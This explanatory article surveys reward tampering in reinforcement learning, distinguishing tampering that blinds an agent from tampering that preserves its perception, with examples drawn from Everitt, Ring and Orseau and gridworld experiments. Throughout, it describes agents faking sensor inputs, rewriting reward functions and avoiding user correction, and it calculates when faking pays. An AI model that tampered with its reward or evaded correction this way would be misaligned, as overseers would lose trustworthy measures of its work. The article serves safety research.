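# Reward tampering that blinds an AI agent and reward tampering that leaves its perception intact

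## How information becomes reward, and where it can be corrupted

Reward tampering occurs when an AI agent interferes with the process that produces its own reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where the term is used, an agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and learns or plans to get as much reward as it can. Designers choose the reward so that doing the task well earns a high total. An agent that can interfere with the process producing the reward can also raise the total without doing the task.

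How tampering affects an agent's perception depends on which part of the process that produces its reward the agent alters. An agent that changes only the reward still sees the world as it is, but one that falsifies its own observations or beliefs no longer knows what is going on around it.

### From the room to the reward number

One example is a household robot that earns reward for a clean living room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a cleaning robot in much the same way.

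The *world state* is the full condition of the room at one moment, including any crumbs under the sofa. A *sensor*, here a camera, turns part of that state into an *observation*, here an image. The *reward function* is a rule, usually a computer program, that takes in the observation and outputs a number, the reward. It might start from ten and subtract one for each dirty patch in the image. The reward then goes to the part of the robot that chooses its actions. If that part is a *learner*, it makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely in future. A *planner* predicts where each course of action would lead and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Many agents combine the two.

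Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this apparatus the reward process and include in it any means by which a user can correct the reward function. They distinguish *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from *intended reward*, which it would receive if the process worked as its designers meant. If the floor is filthy but the camera shows a spotless one, the robot's observed reward is ten and its intended reward is near zero.

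An environment is *partially observable* when the agent's observations, even if accurate, leave out facts about the state that matter to the task. For example, a robot whose camera shows only one end of the room at a time cannot act well on the latest image alone. It needs a *belief state*, a running summary of what it has observed so far, often expressed as probabilities, such as a 90% chance that there is dirt behind the sofa. To plan, it also needs a *world model*, the part of the agent that represents the state of the room and predicts how actions will change it. The world model might predict, for instance, that a pass with the vacuum will probably leave the floor behind the sofa clean.

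So the reward function scores observations, and the agent uses them to choose its actions. The reward function and the agent may get their observations from the same camera or from separate ones, and much of what follows depends on whether they share one.

### Five places to interfere

Suppose the robot can alter any part of itself or of the equipment in the room. The floor is dirty and stays dirty. There are five places where the robot could intervene and collect the full ten points anyway:

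| Where the robot interferes | What it might do | What it still knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reward number | Writes a ten into the memory cell from which its learning algorithm reads the reward | Everything it knew before; its camera and its map still show the dirt |
| The reward function | Edits the scoring program so that every image earns a ten | Everything it knew before |
| A sensor that only the reward function reads | Tapes a photograph of a clean floor over a ceiling camera whose images go only to the scoring program | Everything it knew before, because it steers by a camera of its own |
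| A sensor it shares with the reward function | Tapes the photograph over the one camera that serves both | What it remembers, and whatever its other sensors pick up; it can no longer see the floor |
| Its own beliefs | Rewrites its map so that every patch of floor counts as clean | Nothing about the dirt, until fresh observations correct the map |

Covering the shared camera or rewriting the map deprives the robot of its knowledge of the room, while overwriting the number, editing the program or covering the ceiling camera does not. Tampering blinds an agent only if it overwrites something the agent also uses to choose its actions. Tampering that meets this condition is *blinding tampering*, and tampering that leaves the agent with accurate information it still uses is *perception-preserving tampering*. The size of the alteration doesn't matter, since a robot can replace its entire reward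 function and still see as well as before, but a postcard stuck over its only lens blinds it.

The same physical act can therefore be either kind of tampering. Putting a photograph over a camera lens blinds a robot unless it has a separate camera to steer by. An observer who sees this happen cannot tell whether the robot has been blinded without knowing what else uses that camera.

Blinding can also be partial. The robot with the covered lens may still have bump sensors, and it has its memory, which probably includes taping up the photograph. If its world model was good enough to predict that the trick would increase its reward, the robot should also be able to use that model to discount the picture of a clean floor. But it no longer gets new information from its camera, so it won't find out about a glass that somebody drops tomorrow.

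Rewriting beliefs differs from the other four cases. It raises reward only if the reward function scores the robot's belief state instead of a camera image, a design some researchers favour for other reasons. Even then, a working camera would keep delivering pictures of dirt, so the robot would have to keep rewriting its map or stop the camera from updating it.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulation close to the ceiling-camera case. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, including any covered by a rug. Osei trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, on changes in the sensor's count, plus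 a small bonus for moving towards its current target. After 500 rounds of training, the robot reached a count of 23, used the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin. The network's input has a separate code for "dirt under a rug", so the rug hides the dirt only from the sensor. The robot has the information that the floor is dirty, but its reward gives it no reason to remove the hidden dirt.

### Gaming a rule and tampering with the process

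An agent can also collect reward it should not get while every part of the reward process works. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the robot earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes in order to clean them. The camera records accurately, the program counts correctly and the number arrives unaltered, but the designers wrote a bad rule. This is usually called *specification gaming*, or just gaming, and it is a different failure from tampering.

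The notation of Everitt and colleagues, slightly simplified, shows where the border runs. Write *s* for the state of the world, *o* for the observation and *r* for the reward:

*o* = O(*s*; θ_O)

*r* = R(*o*; θ_R)

Here θ_O describes how the sensor's readings relate to task-relevant facts, and θ_R represents the reward function's settings. A gaming agent changes neither, but steers the world into a state *s* where *r* is high and the intended reward is low. *Input tampering* pushes θ_O outside the range the designers allowed for, so that the reward function scores false information. *Reward function tampering* changes θ_R, either directly or by corrupting the feedback used to train the reward function. An agent that overwrites *r* bypasses both θ_O and θ_R.

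*Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short reference post by the researcher who writes as leogao, makes the same four distinctions in words. Its examples of faked input are sensor tampering and virtual reality, and one of its examples of a changed reward function is meditation. It uses "wireheading" only for tampering directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, as when a program sets its own reward register or a person takes a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine receptors. Everitt and colleagues make one fewer distinction, because they group seizing the reward program's output with editing its code.

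Leogao adds that gaming is "caring about the real world in the wrong way", while the other three categories are ways of not caring about it. This fairly describes what the reward still depends on, but not what the agent can still see, and Osei's robot shows that the two are separate. In leogao's scheme, the photograph on the ceiling camera and the photograph on the shared camera are both faked input, and there is no category for an agent that edits its own beliefs. The four categories are the right tool for telling tampering from gaming, but they do not distinguish blinding from perception-preserving tampering.

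The border between reward tampering and gaming is less clear than it looks in the equations. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper, but later describe input tampering as a special variety of gaming in which false input fools the rule. Their test also depends on what the designers meant to allow. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and no designer would object. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that gets reward for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. The two actions are mechanically similar. Osei calls the rug specification gaming, but the rug breaks the link between dirt and sensor reading, so it counts as input tampering by the test of Everitt and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey, sorts what it calls reward hacking into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges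 that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together specify the task. The two kinds of tampering differ in what the agent has in its input, and that is clear for Osei's robot whatever label the rug deserves.

### Wireheading and delusion

The older vocabulary is harder to use, because its two main words have each served for both kinds.

"Wireheading" goes back to an experiment on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for a small electric current delivered to certain parts of the brain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's own account, in which the discovery was partly an accident because the electrode had missed its target in one animal. That rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current, and the experimenters could steer it to almost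 any spot by giving it current for each step in the right direction. On a T-shaped platform, it learned to turn right for the current, and eventually to turn left when they moved the current to the left arm. After 24 hours without food, it ran down an arm baited with mash but stopped halfway, where the current came on, and never reached the food. A rat with a lever stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

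The rats' eyesight was unaffected. They told left from right, relearned the platform when it changed and stopped pressing a lever that no longer worked. By the rule above, this is perception-preserving tampering, with the reservation that the experimenters installed the wire and the rats only used it.

The term "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction of 1969, and AI researchers have since broadened its meaning. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, applies it to an agent that takes control of its "reward signal and/or sensors", which covers both kinds of tampering. In the demonstration, an agent in a grid can step on a tile that lets it modify its sensors. The modification replaces only the reward entry in each observation, with a number of about 10^16, so the agent still sees the grid.

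Stuart Armstrong's post *Defining AI wireheading* imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, threaten the people who set its reward, make all the world's barometers read high, or build a small pressurised dome around each one. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading because each manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of the atmosphere. Pumping the whole atmosphere full of carbon dioxide is a different kind of failure. The definition is sensible, but it covers both tampering that blinds the AI and tampering that leaves its perception intact. An AI that has rewritten its counter can still measure air pressure, while one that has falsified every barometer needs other instruments to do so.

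Recent papers also use "wireheading" in different ways. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as the part of reward hacking that involves "tampering with the observation channel". Formally, a wireheading action affects the agent's observation directly, whereas an honest action affects it only by changing the state of the world. In their experiments, a language model grades its own answer and receives the grade as its reward. Inflating the grade doesn't change the text the model has to read, even though the definition seems to describe blinding. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applies the word to an agent in a maze that earns reward for relieving three internal "needs" and can press a button to reset them. Metoyer classes this as input tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, and distinguishes it from "farming",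 such as dropping a key and picking it up again for the reward. The reset changes the agent's readings of its needs but not its view of the maze.

"Delusion" also has two meanings, which differ in their formal definitions. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the *delusion box*, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The box is a function from observations to observations, so it can replace everything the agent sees. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea and defined "self-delusion" as a function from rewards to rewards, which can replace only the reward. Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it is deluded in their sense, it can see that it has lost but still receives 1. The delusion box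 could make it see a win that never happened.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) linked wireheading to the delusion box. It argued that the delusion box is a precise analogy to the rat and its wire for agents that receive a reward signal, and the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents that don't. The extension is reasonable, but it applies the same word to tampering that leaves perception intact and tampering that blinds the agent. A rat can stimulate its brain through an electrode without changing what it sees. An agent that calculates its own score from everything it observes has no separate reward signal to tamper with, so it may have to falsify its observations to raise the score fraudulently.

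## The delusion box and the agents that blind themselves

Ring and Orseau gave the delusion box to four idealised agents that differ only in what they count as success. An agent that maximises a reward signal can use the box while still perceiving the world. An agent that pursues a goal or tries to predict its observations can generally benefit from the box only by blinding itself. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for it.

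### How the box and the agents work

The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. At each step the inner environment sends out a true observation, *oᵉ*, and the box turns it into the observation that the agent receives, *o*:

*o* = *d*(*oᵉ*)

The function *d* is a program that the agent writes. Every action *a* = ⟨*d*, *aᵉ*⟩ has two parts. The box runs *d* at that step, and *aᵉ* is an ordinary action, such as a movement, that goes to the inner environment. At the start, *d* leaves every observation unchanged. For the household robot, the box would be a screen over the camera lens on which the robot could display any picture, including the real room.

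The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts and must learn this by exploring. P(DB) is the probability it assigns to a delusion box existing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their arguments require. They also assume that the inner environment cannot read the box's program.

All four agents follow the pattern of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent treats the world as a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations. It doesn't know which program, so it starts with all of them, gives each a weight (AIXI gives shorter programs more) and discards any whose output doesn't match what it has observed.

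To choose an action, the agent looks ahead. Write *h* for the history so far, meaning every action taken and every observation received, and ρ(*o* | *ha*) for the probability the agent gives to observing *o* if it now takes action *a*. The value of the action is an average over all the observations that might follow:

*v*(*ha*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*)

The value of a history is the score it earns at that moment plus the value of the best action available next:

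*v*(*h*) = *w* × *u*(*h*) + max *v*(*ha*)

The utility function *u* gives the score, and the horizon function *w* weights each score by how far in the future it comes. The agent follows the calculation down every branch and takes the action with the highest value. No real computer could do this in full, but Ring and Orseau use this idealized agent to ask what an agent would do if it planned perfectly. They present their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", a looser standard than theorems and proofs.

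The utility function takes in a history, and the history contains only what came out of the box. The true observation *oᵉ* appears nowhere in the two formulas, so the agent loses no points for having replaced it. The four agents differ only in *u* and *w*:

| Agent | What earns a score | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives as part of each observation | Every step up to a fixed distance ahead, all equally |
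| Goal seeker | One point, once, when its observations satisfy the goal | Each step of delay halves the point |
| Prediction seeker | One point for each observation it predicts correctly | Every step up to a fixed distance ahead, all equally |
| Knowledge seeker | Having ruled out as many candidate worlds as possible, by weight | A single step, a fixed distance ahead |

### How sure an agent must be before it uses the box

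The reward maximiser's observation is a pair, ⟨*õ*, *r*⟩, where *r* is the reward and *õ* is everything else the agent observes. The agent can program the box to leave *õ* unchanged and replace *r* with 1, the maximum reward. Whether this is worth trying depends on how likely the box is to exist, and Ring and Orseau work out a limit from assumptions that favour earning reward without the box.

Suppose that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. Then using the box is worth at least

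P(DB) × 1

Now let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone in a world that has one, and suppose that in a world without a box honest work earns a perfect 1 every time. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most

P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄)

The agent will use the box once P(DB) exceeds the right-hand side, which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

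If honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the limit is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and at that probability both options are worth 0.71. Because the assumptions favour honesty, the agent switches at this point at the latest and may well switch sooner. The limit falls to 0.5 if honest work earns nothing and rises to about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. A higher reward for honest work can therefore delay tampering, but the formula rules it out only when r̄ is exactly 1, which requires an agent that never falls short at its task.

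The goal seeker's test looks only at observations. The robot's goal might be that its camera has shown every corner of the room clean. Let |*o*⁺| be the length of the shortest run of observations that would pass the test, and *l* the number of steps the honest route takes. Each step of delay halves the point, so faking the run is worth at least P(DB) × 2^(−|*o*⁺|) and the honest route at most 2^(−*l*). The goal seeker uses the box once

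P(DB) > 2^(|*o*⁺| − *l*)

If a fake takes three steps and the honest route takes ten, a successful fake is worth 1/8 and honest success 1/1,024. The agent should then try the box if the probability that it exists is above 1/128, or about 0.008, so it should try even when it is 99% sure that there is no box.

The 0.008 limit is low because delay is steeply discounted, so the gap between it and 0.71 is not evidence that goals corrupt an agent faster than rewards do. If the honest route took four steps instead of ten, the limit would be 0.5. If it took three, the same as the fake, under the formula the agent would have no reason to switch.

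Ring and Orseau base their argument about the prediction seeker on how many mistakes it makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining possible worlds, so identifying a world that began with weight ρ takes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes. Suppose that all the worlds containing a delusion box together began with 1/16 of the weight, and the one true world with about a millionth. The agent then becomes convinced that it has a box after about four mistakes, long before the twenty or so it needs to learn how the world works. Once worlds with a box make up more than half the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to show something predictable, such as an endless run of blank frames, and every later prediction is correct.

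### Which agents have to blind themselves

Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's use of the box to human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike the human, "does not lose its capacity to reason or to receive information". The goal seeker and the prediction seeker blind themselves because they have to replace their observations of the world with values of their own. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to the human case.

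The reward maximiser can use the delusion box for perception-preserving tampering, but the goal seeker and the prediction seeker can use it only for blinding tampering. The reward maximiser's score depends only on *r*, a separate entry in the observation, so the agent can falsify *r* and leave *õ* as it was. The other two agents have no such entry. Their scores depend on the observations themselves, which are also their only source of information about the world.

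The reward maximiser can keep its perception intact, but it won't necessarily do so. A program that sets *r* to 1 and passes *õ* through earns as much as one that sets *r* to 1 and fills *õ* with static. In Ring and Orseau's definition, an agent breaks ties between equally valuable actions lexicographically (in effect, alphabetically), so whether this one continues to see could depend on how the programs are listed. It has a reason to keep watching only when something in the world can threaten its reward, as happens later in the same paper, when the environment can rewrite the agent's code.

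The goal seeker's blindness is also limited. If its goal concerned a single indicator light, it could fake the light and leave the rest of the picture alone. Because the goal gives reward only once, the agent in the worked example needs three false observations, and after that the box can't earn it anything more. The prediction seeker has to black out everything unpredictable for as far ahead as it plans, because it can lose points at every step and any part of the scene it can't foresee may lose it one.

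### Knowledge seekers and the problem of noise

The knowledge seeker does best by ruling out as many candidate worlds as it can. In the example above, worlds with a box hold 1/16 of the starting weight. If the agent writes a program that ignores the true observation, it sees the same output in all of those worlds and cannot tell them apart, so the remaining weight never falls below 1/16. Watching the inner environment could bring the weight down to a millionth, so the agent has no reason to stay behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that does what its designers intended.

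In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau says the knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box because an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. It already knows any observation it would fake, so it would learn nothing. Orseau distinguishes seeking knowledge from wanting to predict every possible future. An agent that wanted to predict might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, since it could then predict perfectly even without a delusion box. The knowledge seeker would give such a trap no value.

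Orseau also conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always produce the same observations. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, and Orseau wrote that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". The proof in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that the agent explores as well as possible in the long run also holds only for deterministic environments.

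The trouble is in how the agent measures knowledge. *AIXIjs* sets out the arithmetic. The probability that an agent gives to an observation *e* is a weighted sum over candidate worlds ν:

ξ(*e*) = Σ *w*(ν) × ν(*e*)

An observation can be improbable because the agent is unsure which world it is in, so the weights *w*(ν) are spread out, or because the worlds themselves are random, so each ν(*e*) is small. An *entropy-seeking* agent scores improbable observations highly whatever the cause. In AIXIjs, the Square version scores an observation as −ξ(*e*), and the Shannon version scores it as −log ξ(*e*). Ignoring the cause does no harm in a deterministic world, because only ignorance can make an observation improbable there.

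Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static at each step, and a closed door is equally likely to hide a room or a brick wall. To the Shannon agent, every look at the television is worth log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, no matter how many times it has looked before. Opening the door is worth 1 bit, and only the first time, so the agent never opens it.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the definition. Their agent, KL-KSA, scores the change in its own uncertainty:

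*u* = Ent(*w*) − Ent(*w* | *e*)

The entropy, Ent, measures how widely the agent's belief is spread over candidate worlds. Once KL-KSA knows that the television shows static, another frame doesn't change its beliefs and scores nothing, while the door is still worth 1 bit. Orseau and his co-authors showed that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could not leave. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction between entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents. It adds that an entropy seeker can fail even without noise, if its models are deterministic but the probabilities they assign add up to less than one.

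In *AIXIjs*, John Aslanides tested all three scores in simulated grids. In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", a tile next to the starting square gives off random observations. The Square and Shannon agents stop there and watch, while the KL agent explores normally. Aslanides placed the tile there to catch them, so the demonstration shows that noise can trap these agents, but not how often they would encounter it.

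A less contrived test used a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser, a square that gives a reward with probability 3/4. Aslanides averaged each agent's results over 50 runs of 200 steps. When the agents held separate beliefs about every square, the KL agent visited 98.8% of the reachable squares, Square 86.9% and Shannon 72.7%. When they knew there was exactly one dispenser and only had to locate it, the figures were 77.2%, 66.2% and 65.9%. In that version, the entropy-seeking agents, Square and Shannon, find the dispenser and stay on it because its rewards are the only unpredictable thing left. The KL agent has nothing more to learn and wanders at random, which happens to take it to new squares.

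These numbers support the repair, with some reservations. Aslanides attributes the gap between Square and Shannon to a planning algorithm that handles unbounded scores badly, so the gap has little to do with noise. The entropy seekers also collected more reward than an agent built to maximise it. They had an accidental advantage because the dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, but Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward maximiser's poor performance and could not entirely rule out a bug.

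The repair is also hard to scale. In AIXIjs, the KL agent's planning time grows with the square of the number of candidate worlds, and a large learning system cannot list its candidate worlds at all. Practical exploration methods often reward prediction error instead, which leaves the agent open to distraction by a noisy television again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around such distractions an open problem and proposes rewarding learning progress, which rises and falls with information gain.

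The test environments in *CIG* (2026) resemble the delusion box. When the agent takes a certain action, random content replaces part of its view. The agent controls when this happens but not what appears. In one puzzle, pressing the centre button changes a colour that is irrelevant to the task, so an agent that chases prediction error can keep pressing it and leave the rest of the puzzle unexplored.

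Ring and Orseau's box has no such attraction, because it runs a program that the agent wrote and whose output it can predict. If the box had a source of random numbers, an entropy seeker would have reason to fill its own view with static. It would then be blinding itself, although this kind of agent was supposed to be immune to such tampering. KL-KSA should still refuse, because it learns nothing from static once it has identified it as static.

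The case for knowledge seekers holds if they measure information gain properly rather than surprise, but even then it shows only that they won't deceive themselves. Orseau describes the knowledge seeker as completely autonomous and in no need of a teacher. That also means it has no reward signal that people could use to get it to clean the floor, and nothing in its objective would stop it from taking the sofa apart to find out what is inside.

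### Tampering in simulated grids

In the *AIXIjs* demonstration of tampering, the tile that modifies the agent's sensors overwrites only the reward. A reward maximiser at first searches the grid for a dispenser worth 100 points. Once the tile is within six steps, which is as far ahead as the agent can plan, the agent heads straight to it. Afterwards it stops trying to do anything useful, since every action gives the same reward. This matches Ring and Orseau's prediction that a reward maximiser will tamper. The demonstration doesn't test whether the agent would choose to leave its perception intact, because Aslanides fixed in advance what the tile does.

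Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the software to cover tampering with observations. They distinguish six places where an agent might interfere:

| Target | What the agent does | What it overwrites | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Sets each incoming reward to the maximum | Only the reward | Yes |
| Reward function | Rewrites the rule so that every state earns the maximum | Only the reward | Yes |
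| Observation signal | Replaces each incoming observation with the one that earns most | The whole observation | Yes |
| Observation mapping | Rewrites the process that turns states into observations, so that every state produces the one that earns most | The whole observation | Yes |
| Belief | Overwrites its stored belief with the one that earns most | Its picture of the world | No |
| Belief update | Rewrites its updating rule so that any observation supports that belief | Its picture of the world | No |

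Majha and her co-authors use diagrams of cause and effect to work out which of these an agent has an incentive to attempt. If the state of the world determines the reward directly, the agent has no reason to change its observations, because doing so doesn't affect the reward. They consider it more realistic that the reward depends on the agent's observations, in which case the agent can increase its reward by falsifying them. This agrees with Ring and Orseau's comparison of the reward maximiser and the goal seeker, which used a different method.

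One approach, associated with Hibbard, makes the reward depend on the agent's beliefs. A cleaning robot rewarded this way gains nothing by closing its eyes, but it might gain by editing its stored belief that the room is dirty. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian reasoning would have this incentive, but they point out that exact updating doesn't protect the beliefs if the agent can write to the memory that stores them.

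Their four experiments used grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, each with a blue tile that had a different effect. Two of the tiles changed only the reward, one by replacing the signal (the original AIXIjs demonstration) and the other by replacing the reward function. The other two changed what the agent observed, so that it saw dispensers around it wherever it went. The agents tampered in all four experiments. Those with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. The paper illustrates this with screenshots and sample runs but reports no success rates, so it shows that each kind of tampering can occur but gives little evidence of how often.

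The targets in the table also don't separate harmful changes from helpful ones. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition of wireheading might include an agent that improves its observation process to gather better data. For example, wiping a dirty lens and taping a photograph over it both change the observation mapping.

No experiment put a tile that changes the agent's reward and a tile that changes its view in the same grid, so no agent had to choose between them. If both tiles gave the maximum reward forever, an agent that maximized only its total reward would have no reason to prefer the one that left its view intact.

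## Why it matters whether the agent and the reward function share a sensor

Taping a photograph over the reward function's camera blinds the household robot only if the robot also steers by that camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that an agent has a stronger incentive to fake the reward function's input when the agent and the reward function use different observations, because faking that input leaves the agent's own observations intact.

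### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues base their argument on *causal influence diagrams*, which show what an agent can affect, what it knows when it acts and what it is trying to maximise. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for something the agent maximises (here, reward) and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides.

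In a diagram of the household robot, the first action A₁ affects the state of the room at the next step, S₂, which affects the reward, R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

If the robot can see the whole room, a dotted arrow also runs from S₂ to its next action, A₂. If it can't, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an introduction to the method, replaces that arrow with a circle, O₂, for the observation. The room affects the observation, and the robot bases its next action on the observation.

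An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event would increase its reward. Two rules follow for reading the diagrams:

- An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.
- If every path from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information.

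The second rule explains why a robot might wipe a lens that only the robot uses. A clean lens earns no reward in itself, but it helps the robot choose what to do next.

An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a path shows that the agent may have a reason to interfere, while the absence of a path proves that it has none. The diagrams also assume that the agent understands its situation, and the 2019 paper warns that they are a poor guide to problems caused by limited reasoning.

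### Changing what earns reward

Everitt and colleagues compare the two kinds of tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. In the first version, two settings determine the reward at each step:

*R* = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

The reward function is meant to give +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but at the start it wrongly favours rocks. The grid has a tile for each setting, and stepping on it switches that setting between −1 and +1. Stepping on a third tile, which represents the user, restores both settings to their intended values. The agent is supposed to let the user correct the reward function and then collect diamonds.

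An agent that maximises the reward it receives will instead switch both settings to +1 and collect both diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended settings would give a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, while the altered ones give 3.

The diagram for this grid has two paths from the first action to the next reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → θ₂ → R₂

On the first path, the agent earns reward by moving objects, while on the second it changes what the objects are worth. The second path is perception-preserving tampering because it does not affect what the agent observes. After switching the settings, the agent can still tell a rock from a diamond and still has to find both and push them to the goal.

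Avoiding the user is also tampering here, because the designers assumed that the agent would pass the user and get the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this label depends on how people interpret the grid. Unless someone specifies that the two tiles represent a reward function the agent should leave alone, an agent that steps on them is just playing the game well.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested learning agents on a related grid. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, words on the board spelled out the rules, and the agent could push them. At first the rule gave reward for diamonds, but the agent could push a word so that rocks earned it instead, and there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to do this. It earned more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the current rule, but did much worse at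 collecting diamonds.

### Faking what the reward function sees

In the second version of the grid, the reward rule stays fixed, but the agent can falsify its own view. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to its right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear and it can see clearly again.

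The grid contains one real diamond, which the agent could push into the goal area in two moves. It can get more reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, where its view will show a diamond on every tile. The path responsible for this runs through θ_O, the relationship between the world and the observation:

A₁ → θ_O → O₂ → R₂

This tampering blinds the agent because the agent and the reward function share the same view. With all four tiles covered, the agent sees diamonds everywhere and has to find the goal area from memory, but once there it doesn't need to find anything else.

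### One camera or two

Everitt and colleagues assume a single shared observation to keep the notation simple, and discuss separate ones in a remark. With a shared camera, the observation can affect reward in two ways:

O₂ → R₂

O₂ → A₂ → R₃

An observation shared by the agent and the reward function affects reward in two ways. The reward function scores it immediately, and the agent uses it to choose its next action, which affects later reward. Faking the observation raises the immediate reward but may lower later reward, because the agent acts on worse information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing an observation "somewhat" reduces the agent's incentive to fake it, a point they credit to Ring and Orseau.

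When the agent and the reward function have separate cameras, the reward function's observation affects only the immediate reward, and the agent's observation affects only its actions. The agent can then fake the reward function's observation without losing any information. By the second rule for reading diagrams, the agent's only reason to influence its own observation is to improve it. The household robot would have reason to tape a photograph over the reward function's ceiling camera and to wipe the lens of its own camera.

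However, faking a shared camera's image doesn't always hurt the agent, since information is useful only if it might change what the agent does next. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. If it also navigates by GPS, it can no longer tell where it is, but that doesn't matter because it won't move again. A shared sensor deters tampering only if the agent could still lose reward afterwards and would need the sensor to prevent that.

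### An example over 100 steps

The size of this deterrent depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose the household robot earns 0.6 per step by cleaning and 1 per step with a photograph of a clean floor taped over the camera that feeds its reward function. After each step, there is a 2% chance of an accident that ends all future reward unless the robot prevents it, such as a leak that would destroy its charger. A robot that can see always prevents the accident without losing any reward, while a blinded robot never prevents it.

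Over 100 steps, honest work earns 100 × 0.6 = 60. If the reward function has its own camera, the robot can cover that one and keep watch with the other, so faking earns the full 100. If they share a camera, the robot gets 1 for the first step, but it has only a 98% chance of still earning at the second, 98% of that at the third, and so on:

1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 43

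The robot does better to fake with a separate camera and to work honestly with a shared one. Over 20 steps, it should fake in both cases:

| Steps planned ahead | Honest work | Faking, separate cameras | Faking, shared camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 20 | 16.6 |
| 57 | 34.2 | 57 | 34.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 43.4 |

With a shared camera, the two choices are almost equal at 57 steps, and honest work is better over any longer period. The blinded robot's expected total reward never exceeds 1/0.02 = 50, while the return from honest work keeps growing. The choice depends on how far ahead the robot plans, not how long it will run, so a robot that plans only 20 steps ahead will blind itself even if its owner means to keep it for years.

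Small changes to the assumptions can also reverse the result. If bump sensors let the blinded robot prevent half the accidents, the risk falls to 1% per step. Faking then earns about 63 over 100 steps, slightly more than honest work. The two earn the same amount at a risk of about 1.1%.

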